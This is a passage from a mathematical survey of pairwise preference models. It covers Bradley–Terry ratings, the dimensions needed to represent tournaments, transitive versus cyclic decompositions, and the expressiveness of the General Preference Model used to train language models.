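
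This structure makes it easy to find a ranking that contradicts as few results as possible, a problem that is NP-hard for tournaments in general. If we list the responses in anticlockwise order around the plane, one of the n possible starting points gives a best ranking. For the budget proposals, the list C, A, D, B contradicts only one result, B's win over C.

### Adding planes

Some tournaments that do not fit in one plane would fit if we removed a few responses. Let μ be the smallest number of responses we must remove to leave a locally transitive tournament. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that the whole tournament fits in 2(μ + 1) dimensions.

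They define μ differently, by flipping and ranking the responses so that as few as possible beat a response ranked above them. The two definitions agree. If we delete μ responses, we can flip and rank the rest so that none beats a response above it, then put the deleted ones at the bottom. Only the deleted ones can then beat a response above them. Conversely, if we start from a ranking and delete every response that beats one above it, the remaining results contain no cycle.

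The fit places the remaining responses in one plane, with the deleted ones at the origin. Each deleted response x also gets its own plane, where x is at (1, 0) and every other response j is at (0, 1) if x should beat it or (0, −1) if x should lose. The plane score of x against j is then 1 or −1, as required. In x's plane, all the other responses lie on one line through the origin, so they tie with each other and their earlier results do not change. If x and y are both deleted, x is placed at the origin in y's plane, so that only x's plane decides the result between them.

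For the cycle with Dynamite, μ is 1 and the bound of four dimensions is exact. But the bound can also be far too high. Take nine responses in three groups of three, where the groups form a rock-paper-scissors cycle and so do the three responses in each group. Every response beats all three members of another group, which form a cycle, so one plane is not enough. To leave a locally transitive tournament, we must remove a response from each group, so μ is 3 and the bound is 8. Yet two planes, or four dimensions, are enough. In the first plane, we place the three groups 120 degrees apart, with all members of a group at the same point. In the second, we arrange the members of each group in a cycle, using the same three points for every group. If we make the second plane's scores small enough, they decide the results within groups without changing any between groups.

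We can repeat this construction by replacing each response with another group of three. With m levels there are 3^m responses, and m planes are enough. Five levels give 243 responses in ten dimensions.

The same method works for players in tiers. Veerathu and Rajkumar describe a tennis circuit where the top three players form a cycle but beat everyone else. In their general model, the results within each tier form a locally transitive tournament, and every player beats everyone in the tiers below. They prove that a log-odds matrix of this kind with b tiers has rank at most 4b, which is 12 for three tiers. If the representation only has to reproduce who wins, two planes (four dimensions) are enough for any number of tiers. One plane ranks the tiers, and the other represents the results within every tier, scaled down so that they cannot overturn the ranking between tiers.

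A tournament R fits in a model with a reward and k planes if and only if R with an overall winner added fits in k + 1 planes. To see this, suppose a response W beats every response in R, and everything fits in k + 1 planes. We can choose coordinates so that W sits at (1, 0) in the first plane and at the origin in the others. Each member of R then has a positive second coordinate in the first plane, and we can rescale all its coordinates so that this one equals 1. Its first-plane coordinates are now (r_i, 1), so R fits with a reward and k planes. The argument also works in reverse. When k = 0, rewards can reproduce R if and only if R with an overall winner fits in one plane, which happens exactly when R is a ranking.

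### Patterns that do not fit in four dimensions

Every pattern that doesn't fit in two dimensions contains one of the two excluded patterns of four responses. In 2021, nobody had a complete list of excluded patterns for higher dimensions. Flip classes shorten the search because we need to consider only one member of each, and we can always choose one with an overall winner. Adding an overall winner to a tournament R gives what Rajkumar and colleagues call an R-cone.

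Veerathu and Rajkumar prove that the smallest pattern that does not fit in r dimensions has between r + 2 and 2^r + r + 1 responses. The upper limit comes from the following construction. Any r + 1 vectors in r dimensions are linearly dependent, so we can usually write the last as a weighted sum of the other r. Now add 2^r further responses, one for each possible record of wins and losses against those r, and let all of them lose to the last. One of these records has a win wherever the weight is positive and a loss wherever it is negative. A response with this record must beat the last response, because its advantage is the same weighted sum of its advantages over the other r. But we specified that it loses, so the pattern cannot fit. (If the first r vectors are linearly dependent, a tiny change to them removes the difficulty.)

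For r = 4, this puts the smallest pattern at between 6 and 21 responses, but we can raise the lower limit to 7. With six responses, the four-response formula becomes a 15-term formula called a Pfaffian. Each term divides the responses into three pairs and multiplies the three entries, with a plus or minus sign. The matrix has rank 4 or less exactly when the total is zero. *Determinants of Seidel Tournament Matrices* (Klanderman, Montee and colleagues, 2024) calculates the possible totals when every entry is 1 or −1, and the largest is 9. The total would be 15 in size if all the terms had the same sign, so every tournament on six responses must have terms of both signs. We can therefore make the total positive by enlarging the entries in a positive term, or negative by enlarging those in a negative term. Somewhere between these two choices of margins the total is zero, so every tournament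 on six responses fits in four dimensions.

The same argument shows that every tournament on eight responses fits in six dimensions, because the formula then has 105 terms and Klanderman and colleagues found a maximum of 49. In general, if the number of responses n is even and at least six, a direction-only fit never needs more than n − 2 dimensions.

Rajkumar and colleagues used doubly regular tournaments to find patterns that need many dimensions. In these tournaments, every response beats the same number of others, and the number of opponents that two responses both beat is the same for every pair. The smallest example is the cycle of three. The next has seven responses, numbered 0 to 6, where each response i beats i + 1, i + 2 and i + 4, starting again from 0 after 6. Every response beats three others, and any two responses have exactly one opponent that they both beat.

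Adding an overall winner to a doubly regular tournament gives a matrix of wins and losses in which any two rows are perpendicular. Putting 1s on the diagonal makes it a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. Theoretical computer scientists had already studied how low the rank of a matrix can be if its entries have the same signs as those of a Hadamard matrix.

Their theorems apply to matrices without zeros, but a response's plane score against itself is always zero. Rajkumar and colleagues avoid this problem by using slightly different vectors for a response's row and its column. A small enough difference between the vectors can make every diagonal entry positive without changing the other signs or increasing the rank. So if the tournament fits in d dimensions, some matrix of rank at most d has the signs of the Hadamard matrix.

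The cone over the seven-response tournament does not fit in four dimensions. Rajkumar and colleagues believed this but could prove it only for the next doubly regular tournament, with eleven responses, by ruling out possible combinations of signs one by one. *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* (2026) shows by an exact computer calculation that no matrix of rank 4 has the signs of the standard Hadamard matrix of order eight. All Hadamard matrices of that order are the same up to reordering rows and columns and reversing their signs, which does not affect the rank needed, so the result applies to the cone. We have just seen that six dimensions are enough for any eight responses.

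The smallest pattern that does not fit in four dimensions therefore has seven or eight responses. Rajkumar and colleagues believed the eight-response cone was the smallest, which would mean every tournament on seven responses fits.

### A conjecture that fails for large patterns

For larger cones, the 2021 paper relies on a theorem that Jürgen Forster and Hans Ulrich Simon published in 2006. It says that if a matrix of rank d has the same signs as an n-by-n matrix of 1s and −1s, then

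d · (ρ_1² + … + ρ_d²) ≥ n²,

where ρ_1, …, ρ_d are the d largest singular values of the matrix of 1s and −1s. All the singular values of a Hadamard matrix equal √n, so the inequality becomes d² · n ≥ n², and d must be at least √n. A doubly regular cone with 1,024 responses therefore needs at least 32 dimensions. Forster had already proved the √n bound for the standard Hadamard matrices in 2002. According to Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, it was the first bound for a specific family of matrices that grew as a power of n.

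Rajkumar and colleagues conjectured a much higher requirement, that a doubly regular cone with n responses never fits in n/2 dimensions. The conjecture fails for some cones with more than eight responses, which we can build from the cone with eight. It holds for four responses, which need four dimensions, and for eight, which need six.

The construction replaces each response in a doubly regular cone with a group of four responses. It uses a small symmetric matrix R for results between groups and a small skew-symmetric matrix D for results within them.

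| Row | R | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| 2 | 1, −3, 1, −1 | 1, 0, −1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −3, −1 | 1, 1, 0, −1 |
| 4 | 3, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, 0 |

Suppose a skew-symmetric matrix M of rank r reproduces the original winners. We can replace each entry M_ij with the four-by-four block M_ij · R. The fourth column of R is the sum of the first three, so R has rank 3 and the enlarged matrix has rank 3r. Its diagonal blocks are zero, so members of the same group tie. To break these ties, we add a small multiple of D to every block. This adds at most 4 to the rank, because the same block is added everywhere, and the multiple is too small to change any result between groups.

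Multiplying out the signs shows that any two rows of the new win–loss matrix are again perpendicular, so flips turn the new tournament into a doubly regular cone with four times as many responses. This cone fits in 3r + 4 dimensions. Starting from the cone with eight responses and six dimensions, we get the following sequence.

| Responses | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions ruled out by the conjecture |
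|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 32 | 22 | 16 |
| 128 | 70 | 64 |
| 512 | 214 | 256 |

The last row contradicts the conjecture. Each step multiplies the number of responses by four but the number of dimensions by only slightly more than three, so the gap keeps growing. Other doubly regular cones of the same sizes may still need more than n/2 dimensions.

### Almost all tournaments need many dimensions

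Rajkumar and colleagues proved that some tournaments on n responses need at least about √n dimensions, and noted that their conjecture would raise this bound to a constant fraction of n. We can prove without the conjecture that the number needed in the worst case is proportional to n, because there are more tournaments than a small number of dimensions can represent. Noga Alon, Péter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl used this kind of counting argument for general sign matrices in 1985.

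If each of n responses has d coordinates, the whole model has nd numbers. The log-odds for each pair are a polynomial of degree 2 in those numbers, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The question is how many different combinations of signs these polynomials can produce. The necessary theorem comes from Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*. It says that m polynomials of degree at most k in N variables, with m at least N, can produce at most

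(4ekm / N)^N

combinations of positive and negative signs, where e ≈ 2.718. Substituting k = 2, m = n(n − 1)/2 and N = nd, we find that at most

(4e(n − 1) / d)^(nd)

tournaments fit in d dimensions. The total number of tournaments on n labelled responses is 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

If n − 1 = 15d, the first number is (60e)^(nd), or about 2^(7.35nd), and the second is 2^(7.5nd), so only a tiny fraction of tournaments fit in d dimensions. With 121 responses, for example, the probability that a randomly chosen tournament fits in eight dimensions is below 2^(−145). As n grows, almost all tournaments need more than (n − 1)/15 dimensions. No tournament needs more than n, so the number of dimensions needed in the worst case grows in proportion to n.

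For doubly regular cones with fewer than about 225 responses, the √n bound is stronger because √n is larger than n/15. The counting bound applies to almost every tournament, but it does not provide a specific example that needs that many dimensions.

The same calculation lowers the upper limit on the size of the smallest pattern that does not fit in r dimensions. Veerathu and Rajkumar's limit of 2^r + r + 1 responses grows exponentially with r, and they left finding a better one as an open problem. Some tournament on 15r + 1 responses does not fit, so the new limit grows only in proportion to r. For eight dimensions, the limit falls from 265 responses to 121.

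Allowing some mistakes does not help much with random tournaments. If a model may predict the wrong winner in up to 10% of pairs, each tournament it can represent exactly also covers the roughly 2^(0.47 · n(n − 1)/2) others that differ from it within that limit. Repeating the count still shows that almost all tournaments need more than (n − 1)/32 dimensions.

For Hadamard matrices, however, allowing some wrong signs can greatly reduce the dimension needed. Bindua and colleagues study a version of sign-rank in which each column has a fixed vector, but a row's vector may depend on how much weight each column receives. The row's vector must then give the right sign on all but a fixed share of the weight. Under this definition, the dimension for the standard Hadamard matrices grows more slowly than any power of n, compared with at least √n when every sign must be right. Random sign matrices still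 need on the order of n / (log n)² dimensions.

These results are for random tournaments, where every comparison is an independent coin toss, so knowing that A beats B and B beats C gives no information about whether A beats C. Real preferences usually have more structure, and structured patterns can cover many items without needing many dimensions.

| Pattern of winners | Dimensions for a direction-only fit |
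|---|---|
| Ranking of any length | 2 |
| Single cycle of any length | 2 |
| Any locally transitive tournament | 2 |
| Single cycle plus an overall winner | 4 |
| Locally transitive tiers stacked in order | at most 4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors nested m deep, with 3^m responses | at most 2m |
| Doubly regular tournament of seven plus an overall winner | 6 |
| Almost all tournaments on n responses | proportional to n, between about n/15 and n |

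## 2022 to 2024: preferences without cycles that Bradley–Terry still gets wrong

Any ranking can be reproduced by some set of Bradley–Terry rewards. But training picks the rewards that best match the probabilities, and these can put the responses in the wrong order, as in the earlier example from Xing's attention model. Bertrand and colleagues had already found this problem in a family of three-response tables, and proposed rating each response by its position in a plane instead.

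### A ranking that Bradley–Terry reverses

In one family of examples, response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 with the same probability γ, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities exceed one half, so the correct ranking is 1, 2, 3. Suppose γ is 55% and δ is 95%. If each pair is compared once, response 1 wins 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 comparisons on average, and response 2 wins 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. With response 3's reward set to 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives response 1 a reward of 0.89 and response 2 a reward of 1.33, so it wrongly ranks response 2 first.

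Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit always orders responses by expected wins if judges see every pair equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted total equals its actual total. If we count an even contest of each response against itself, this means

Σ_j P_ij = Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j).

The right-hand side is f(r_i), where f(x) = Σ_j σ(x − r_j). The function f is the same for every response and increases with x, so a response with more expected wins has a higher reward.

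In the three-response family, the fit therefore puts response 2 first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. This happens for one sixth of the possible combinations of γ and δ, all with γ below two thirds. Xing's example, with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 88%, belongs to this family.

Any table of three responses fits exactly in one plane. If all the points lie above the horizontal axis, we can write the coordinates of response i as (v_i s_i, v_i) with v_i positive, and the plane score becomes

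L_ij = v_i v_j (s_i − s_j).

Bertrand and colleagues call s the strength and v the consistency. The stronger response is always more likely to win, and the two consistencies multiply the difference in strength. If every v is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In our example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.083, 2.427 and 1.213 reproduce all three probabilities. Response 1 is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps its probabilities of winning close to one half. The individual values are hard to interpret because the probabilities don't determine them uniquely. Strengths of 1, 0.98 and 0 with consistencies of 0.819, 12.256 and 0.245 give the same probabilities, but now response 1 is more consistent than response 3 rather than less.

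The reversal is possible because response 1 beats response 3 less often than response 2 does, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. When that condition holds, a higher-ranked response does at least as well against every opponent, so ordering by wins agrees with the ranking, as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes. Our table satisfies only moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires P_ik to be at least the smaller of P_ij and P_jk when both are at least one half. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) places the moderate condition between the strong one and the weak one, which only rules out cycles.

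Even under strong stochastic transitivity, Bradley–Terry can rank players in the wrong order if some pairs meet more often than others. In an example from Tang and colleagues, player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest of the five players and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 loses 99% of its games against the strongest player and wins 70% against the second weakest. The fit rates player 3 at 4.60 and player 2 at 0.89. Resampling 10,000 simulated games gives 90% intervals of 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2, so the usual check for sampling error does not reveal the mistake.

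### When a plane holds a ranking and when it holds a cycle

We saw earlier that the points in a plane form a ranking if they fit within an angle of less than 180 degrees, and contain a cycle if they surround the origin, meaning that the origin lies inside their convex hull. Bertrand and colleagues prove that in the second case a single cycle passes through all the responses. They call such a table fully cyclic.

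To prove this, we sort the points by angle around the origin. When they surround the origin, every gap between neighbours is less than 180 degrees, so each response beats the next one anticlockwise. The last also beats the first, which makes a cycle through all of them.

The theorem excludes gaps of exactly 180 degrees, which put the origin on the border of the hull. For example, if A, B and C are at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. These preferences are neither cyclic nor transitive. Moving C slightly one way produces a ranking, and moving it the other way produces a cycle.

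The proof also needs every point to lie in a different direction from the origin, a condition that Bertrand and colleagues do not state. Suppose we add a second copy of Rock to rock-paper-scissors. The points still surround the origin, but both copies of Rock beat only Scissors, so a cycle through all four responses would have to visit Scissors twice, and only cycles of three remain.

They next prove that at most one plane in the decomposition of a table is transitive. We can rotate a transitive plane so that all its points lie above the horizontal axis, which makes their second coordinates all positive. If two planes were transitive, we would have two lists of positive second coordinates, and the sum of the products of corresponding entries would be positive. But lists from different planes are perpendicular, so this sum must be zero.

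On this basis, Bertrand and colleagues call a whole game transitive if its largest plane is transitive.

### A ranking with the highest possible rank

Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic even though its log-odds matrix has rank only 2, and preferences without cycles can have a high-rank matrix. For example, suppose n responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins with a probability of about 73%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Every off-diagonal entry of the log-odds matrix is then 1 or −1.

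If n is even, this matrix has full rank, as we saw earlier for locally transitive tournaments. The same is true of every tournament with equal margins and an even number of responses. The determinant is the square of the Pfaffian, which is then a sum of an odd number of terms, each 1 or −1, so it cannot be zero. *On determinants of tournaments and D_k* (Zeng and You, 2024) states that the determinant of any such tournament is the square of an odd integer. So when all margins are equal and n is even, a perfect ranking and a tournament full of cycles give matrices of the same rank.

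For four responses, the λ values are the positive solutions of

t⁴ − 6t² + 1 = 0,

a special case of a formula in *Hermitian adjacency matrix of digraphs and mixed graphs* (2015). They are √2 + 1 ≈ 2.414 and √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. The larger plane places the responses in order at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, all at the same distance from the origin. The table shows how the two planes add up to log-odds of 1 for every pair, and compares the probabilities from the larger plane with those from the best Bradley–Terry fit.

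| Places apart in the ranking | Log-odds, larger plane | Log-odds, smaller plane | Share from larger plane | Share from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 70% | 62% or 63% |
| 2 | 1.207 | −0.207 | 77% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 70% | 83% |

The larger plane gets all six winners right and accounts for 97% of the sum of squares. The smaller plane is fully cyclic, with response 1 beating 4, 4 beating 2, 2 beating 3, and 3 beating 1. The preferences still contain no cycle, and the smaller plane only corrects the sizes of the margins.

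The same pattern holds for any even n. The largest plane spaces the responses evenly over half a circle, so it predicts every winner. With 100 responses, it accounts for 82% of the sum of squares. By the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, at least 49 of the 50 planes are not transitive, even though the table as a whole is.

A full-rank table need not take more data to learn, either. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, study all tables that satisfy a form of stochastic transitivity, such as our equal-margin ranking. They prove that the best estimator learns these tables at the same rate as Bradley–Terry tables, although computing that estimator is much harder.

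### Rankings made entirely of cyclic planes

Nelson Vadori and Rahul Savani, in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, agree that Bradley–Terry can misrank a transitive table, but they show with a four-player example that the largest plane can misrank one too.

| Pair | True share | Bradley–Terry | Largest plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 94% | 79% | 91% |
| 1 against 3 | 60% | 67% | 64% |
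| 1 against 4 | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| 2 against 3 | 53% | 35% | 41% |
| 2 against 4 | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| 3 against 4 | 81% | 70% | 57% |

The true ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4. Both models reverse players 2 and 3, whose contest is close, because they give more weight to the lopsided results elsewhere in the table. Other points in a plane would reproduce the ranking but fit the probabilities less well.

Their second example is a five-player ranking of the kind mentioned earlier, which splits into two cyclic planes. Each entry in the table below is 2P − 1, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

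| Pair | Whole table | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 1 against 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1 against 5 | 0.01 | −0.34 | 0.35 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.01 | −0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 against 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 2 against 5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 3 against 4 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 3 against 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
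| 4 against 5 | 0.99 | 0.994 | −0.004 |

In the first plane, player 1 beats 2, 2 beats 5, and 5 beats 1. In the second, 1 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. Adding the planes cancels every reversal and leaves the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

Bertrand and colleagues mainly decompose log-odds, not 2P − 1, but their interpretation fails for log-odds too. Any skew-symmetric matrix is the log-odds matrix of some set of probabilities, so we can read the same numbers as log-odds. The wins then have probabilities of 50.2%, 60.6% or 72.9%, and the ranking still splits into two cyclic planes.

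Vadori and Savani describe such cases as rare. The opposite error is also possible. In the earlier voting example with four budget proposals, the majorities contain two cycles, but the largest plane is a ranking. We therefore can't tell from the largest plane alone whether the preferences contain a cycle, and have to check the signs in the whole table.

### Transforming the probabilities before fitting

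Vadori and Savani's remedy is to change the sizes of the margins before fitting the rewards. They write each probability as x = 2P − 1 and replace x with

tanh(βx) / β,

where β is a positive number. The function is increasing and keeps the sign of x, so every winner stays the same. A large β flattens the differences between big and small wins. After fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the transformed table, they apply the inverse function to its predictions. They call the result hyperbolic Elo.

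We can use the rule about expected wins to see why this works. In a table without cycles or ties, let m be the smallest winning margin after the transformation and M the largest. If i beats j, then i also beats everyone j beats. Compare their total margins over all opponents. Their own contest favours i by at least 2m. Against each of the other n − 2 responses, i can fall behind j by at most M − m. So i has the higher total if

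2m > (n − 2)(M − m), or equivalently M/m < n/(n − 2).

The fit orders responses by expected wins, so it then gives the correct ranking. Vadori and Savani's theorem also requires the transformed margins to be small, but this argument holds without that condition.

For three responses, the limit on M/m is 3. In the table with probabilities of 55%, 55% and 95%, the margins are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so M/m is 9. Setting β = 4 lowers M/m to 2.63, and the fit puts response 1 first, but the probabilities get worse.

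| | 1 against 2 | 1 against 3 | 2 against 3 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 55% | 55% | 95% | 0.525 |
| One plane | 55% | 55% | 95% | 0.525 |
| Bradley–Terry | 39% | 71% | 79% | 0.595 |
| Transformed, β = 4 | 51% | 61% | 60% | 0.639 |

With 100 responses, the limit on M/m is about 1.02, so every win counts almost equally. The method then does little more than count how many rivals each response beats, and that count alone would give the ranking without any model. The ranking also becomes sensitive to sampling error, since a 51% majority counts nearly as much as a 95% one. To update the ratings after each game, Vadori and Savani's rule also needs the average result so far for every pair, or 4,950 averages for 100 players.

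A transformation can work much better when it matches the way the probabilities arise. Hamilton and colleagues consider players who choose only between Rock and Scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. If player i chooses Rock with probability x_i, then

2P_ij − 1 = x_i − x_j.

The margins add up exactly, but the log-odds do not. If three players choose Rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. Adding the log-odds of the two 70% results would predict only 84% for the last pair. One number per player can describe every probability here if we don't require the logistic curve.

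Vadori and Savani also use their transformation to give another proof that every ranking has sign-rank two.

Their full method trains a neural network to learn suitable transformations along with one transitive plane and several cyclic ones. They tested it on 20 versions of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The network gave seven versions separate scores, gave the next twelve, which form a cycle, the same score, and put the last version below them.

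### Predicting hidden results

Bertrand and colleagues compared the models by hiding 20% of the entries in a table and predicting them from the rest. In one experiment, they mixed the log-odds of a Bradley–Terry game with those of a cyclic game in one plane. The table below gives the root-mean-square error on the hidden entries, in percentage points.

| Bradley–Terry game's share of the mix | Bradley–Terry | One plane | Two planes |
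|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 18.4 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 25.1 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 28.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A single plane fits preferences almost perfectly when they are purely a ranking or purely a cycle, but it fits an equal mix of the two barely better than Bradley–Terry does. The sum of a ranking and a cycle can have matrix rank 4, so it generally needs two planes.

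They also analysed more than 4.7 million chess games between strong players on Lichess, and 1.7 million StarCraft games. For pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times, the fitted plane was transitive. The StarCraft plane was less clearly transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. When they predicted hidden StarCraft results, the second coordinate caused overfitting, so they added a penalty that pulls every consistency towards 1, the Bradley–Terry value. The plane could then predict better than Bradley–Terry, but by a smaller margin than in the tables of games between computer programs.

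Vadori and Savani tested their network on nine games, including Connect Four and small versions of Go and Hex, with up to 100 players in each table. They hid 10% of the entries and gave each plane method three planes. Their network predicts 95% to 99% of winners in the headline figures, which combine hidden entries with those used in training. The separate figures for hidden and training entries, averaged over the nine games, are less favourable.

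| Model | Winners right, training entries | Winners right, hidden entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 85% | 81% |
| Multidimensional Elo | 95% | 89% |
| Planes only | 95% | 89% |
| Learned transformations | 98% | 85% |

On hidden entries, the network did worse than ordinary planes in eight of the nine games, and worse than Bradley–Terry in five. During training it uses the transformation that fits each entry best, so it can easily overfit. The experiment also provides little evidence about transitive tables, because 67 of the 81 tables contained a cycle through every player, and Vadori and Savani switched off the transitive plane for those.

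These experiments predict missing entries in tables of win rates, but a rating system usually has to learn from individual wins and losses, and many pairs never meet. Tang and colleagues tested prediction under these conditions on eight datasets of games and chatbot comparisons. Statistical tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all eight, yet in five of them Elo ratings predicted the next result better than a model made only of planes. In tennis, for example, the log loss was 0.624 for Elo and 0.637 for the planes. For the card game Hearthstone, with only 27 types of deck and about 4,600 games for each, the model made of planes did better, at 0.685 against 0.690.

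Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of data per player. In their simulations of transitive tables that do not follow Bradley–Terry, Elo did well when 1,000 players shared 100,000 games, but more flexible models could overtake it when only 100 players shared that many. A plane model has more coordinates to estimate, and with few games, errors in those coordinates can hurt predictions more than Elo's wrong assumption does. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models, was an exception. It had about 23,000 comparisons for each of 129 models, but even when both were fitted to all the results, the best plane model was hardly better than the best Bradley–Terry model.

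## 2024 to 2026: what the theorems for language-model preference models establish

The plane models so far give coordinates to a fixed list of players and fit them to those players' results. A language model may write a response that nobody has compared with anything, so a preference model for training one has to compute the coordinates from the text. Zhang and colleagues built such a model, the General Preference Model, first released in 2024. They proved that vectors of this kind can represent any table of preferences. The proof is correct, but it lets the number of dimensions grow with the number of responses, while a trained model's vectors have a fixed number of dimensions. In 2026, Huang and colleagues published a theorem about responses that beat every member of a cycle. Half of the theorem is false as stated, although we can prove a corrected version.

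### From text to coordinates

Like a reward model, the General Preference Model starts from a trained language model and adds small new layers. One layer reads the language model's internal state after the prompt and response and produces 2k numbers, two for each of k planes. Another reads only the prompt and gives each plane l a weight λ_l of zero or more, so a plane can count heavily for one prompt and hardly at all for another. If response i has coordinates (a_il, b_il) in plane l, the log-odds of i against j are

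L_ij = (1/β) · Σ_l λ_l (a_il b_jl − b_il a_jl),

where β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the experiments. Training minimises the same log loss as for a reward model. The comparison rule has no learned numbers apart from the weights, and this costs nothing, because a change of coordinates turns any other skew-symmetric rule into this one.

### The expressiveness theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any skew-symmetric table L for n responses. The proof gives each response its own plane. In the plane for response l, l is at (1, 0) and every other response j is at (0, L_lj/2), so l scores L_lj/2 against j, and the other responses tie with each other. The plane for j contributes the other half of L_lj in the same way. The remaining planes add nothing to this pair's score, so the total is L_lj.

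This uses far more coordinates than necessary. By the rank theorem, n coordinates per response are enough if n is even, and n − 1 if n is odd.

| Responses | Coordinates in the expressiveness theorem | Coordinates that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 |

A second theorem in the same paper reaches the lower figure for even n by splitting the table into planes of rotation. Some tables have the highest possible rank, so no general theorem about exact fits can improve on that figure.

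### What a fixed number of coordinates allows

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 2, 4, 6 and 8 coordinates. A model with eight coordinates gives every prompt a table of rank at most 8, however many responses we sample.

Applying the theorem to each small batch of responses separately does not remove this limit, because each response has one vector per prompt, which the model must use against every opponent. For example, any three of Rock, Paper, Scissors and Dynamite fit exactly in one plane, but all four together do not.

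If the vectors can have any length, eight coordinates are enough to fit the preferences among any nine responses exactly, or to match which response is preferred in each pair among any ten. But as we saw earlier, almost no tournament on 121 responses fits in eight dimensions. Eight may still be enough for real preferences, but we can only find out from data. The theorem also assumes that we can choose the vectors freely, so it doesn't show whether a network can learn to produce suitable vectors from text.

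A classifier that reads both responses together has no such limit, because it computes each entry of the table separately. Zhang and colleagues describe one that joins the prompt and two responses into a single input, and another that prompts a language model to act as an expert rater and answer 1 or 2. We can make such a classifier exactly skew-symmetric by running it on both orders of the responses and taking half the difference between the two log-odds, but this doubles the number of runs.

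| Responses | Runs of a vector model | Runs of a pair classifier, one order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

The vector model still compares every pair of vectors, so part of its computation also grows with the square of the number of responses. But with four planes, each comparison takes about a dozen multiplications, while one run of even a small language model takes billions. The reduction in computation is modest when there are few responses. In their own training, Huang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, for which a pair classifier would need two to four times as many language-model runs as the vector model.

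### Vectors of length one

In practice, Zhang and colleagues rescale each response's vector to length 1, so that the squares of its 2k coordinates add up to 1. This stabilises training and caps the log-odds at the largest λ_l divided by β. Their expressiveness theorem does not include this restriction, so we need to work out how it limits the preferences the model can express.

Fitting only the directions of the response vectors can give the same winners as fitting their lengths too, because dividing a response's vector by its length multiplies all its scores by the same positive number.

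An exact fit with unit-length vectors may need one more plane. Suppose vectors of various lengths reproduce a table in k planes, and let M be the length of the longest. Dividing every vector by M leaves none longer than 1 and divides all the log-odds by M². We then add a plane and place each response in it at (√(1 − m²), 0), where m is the length of its rescaled vector, so that every full vector has length 1. The extra plane adds nothing to any score because the new points all lie in the same direction from the origin. Multiplying the λ values by M² restores the original log-odds. The layer that takes the prompt as input can do this, since M is the same for all responses to a prompt.

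The argument works for any finite set of responses. It fails for an infinite set whose log-odds grow without limit, because the cap on the log-odds rules out an exact fit. With eight coordinates, the argument guarantees an exact fit to any seven responses instead of nine, because one of the four planes may have to hold the padding.

With a single plane there is no room for padding, and the formula becomes

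L_ij = c · sin(t_j − t_i), with c = λ/β,

which is the model with one angle per response from the section on scalar rewards. It cannot exactly match Bradley–Terry rewards that take three or more different values. Suppose i lies at an angle α clockwise of j, and j at an angle γ clockwise of a third response h, with α, γ and their sum all below 180 degrees. Then

sin(α + γ) = sin α cos γ + cos α sin γ < sin α + sin γ,

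so the log-odds of i against h are always less than the sum of the other two. Bradley–Terry requires them to be equal.

We can still approximate the Bradley–Terry log-odds, r_i − r_j, as closely as we like. If we place response i at an angle of −r_i/c radians, the log-odds are c · sin((r_i − r_j)/c), which approaches r_i − r_j as c grows. For our earlier rewards of 2.773, 1.386 and 0, setting c = 10 gives each response a 79.9% chance of beating the one ranked just below it (the exact figure is 80%) and the top response a 93.9% chance of beating the bottom one (exactly 94.1%). Because β is 0.1, a λ of 1 is enough to give c = 10.

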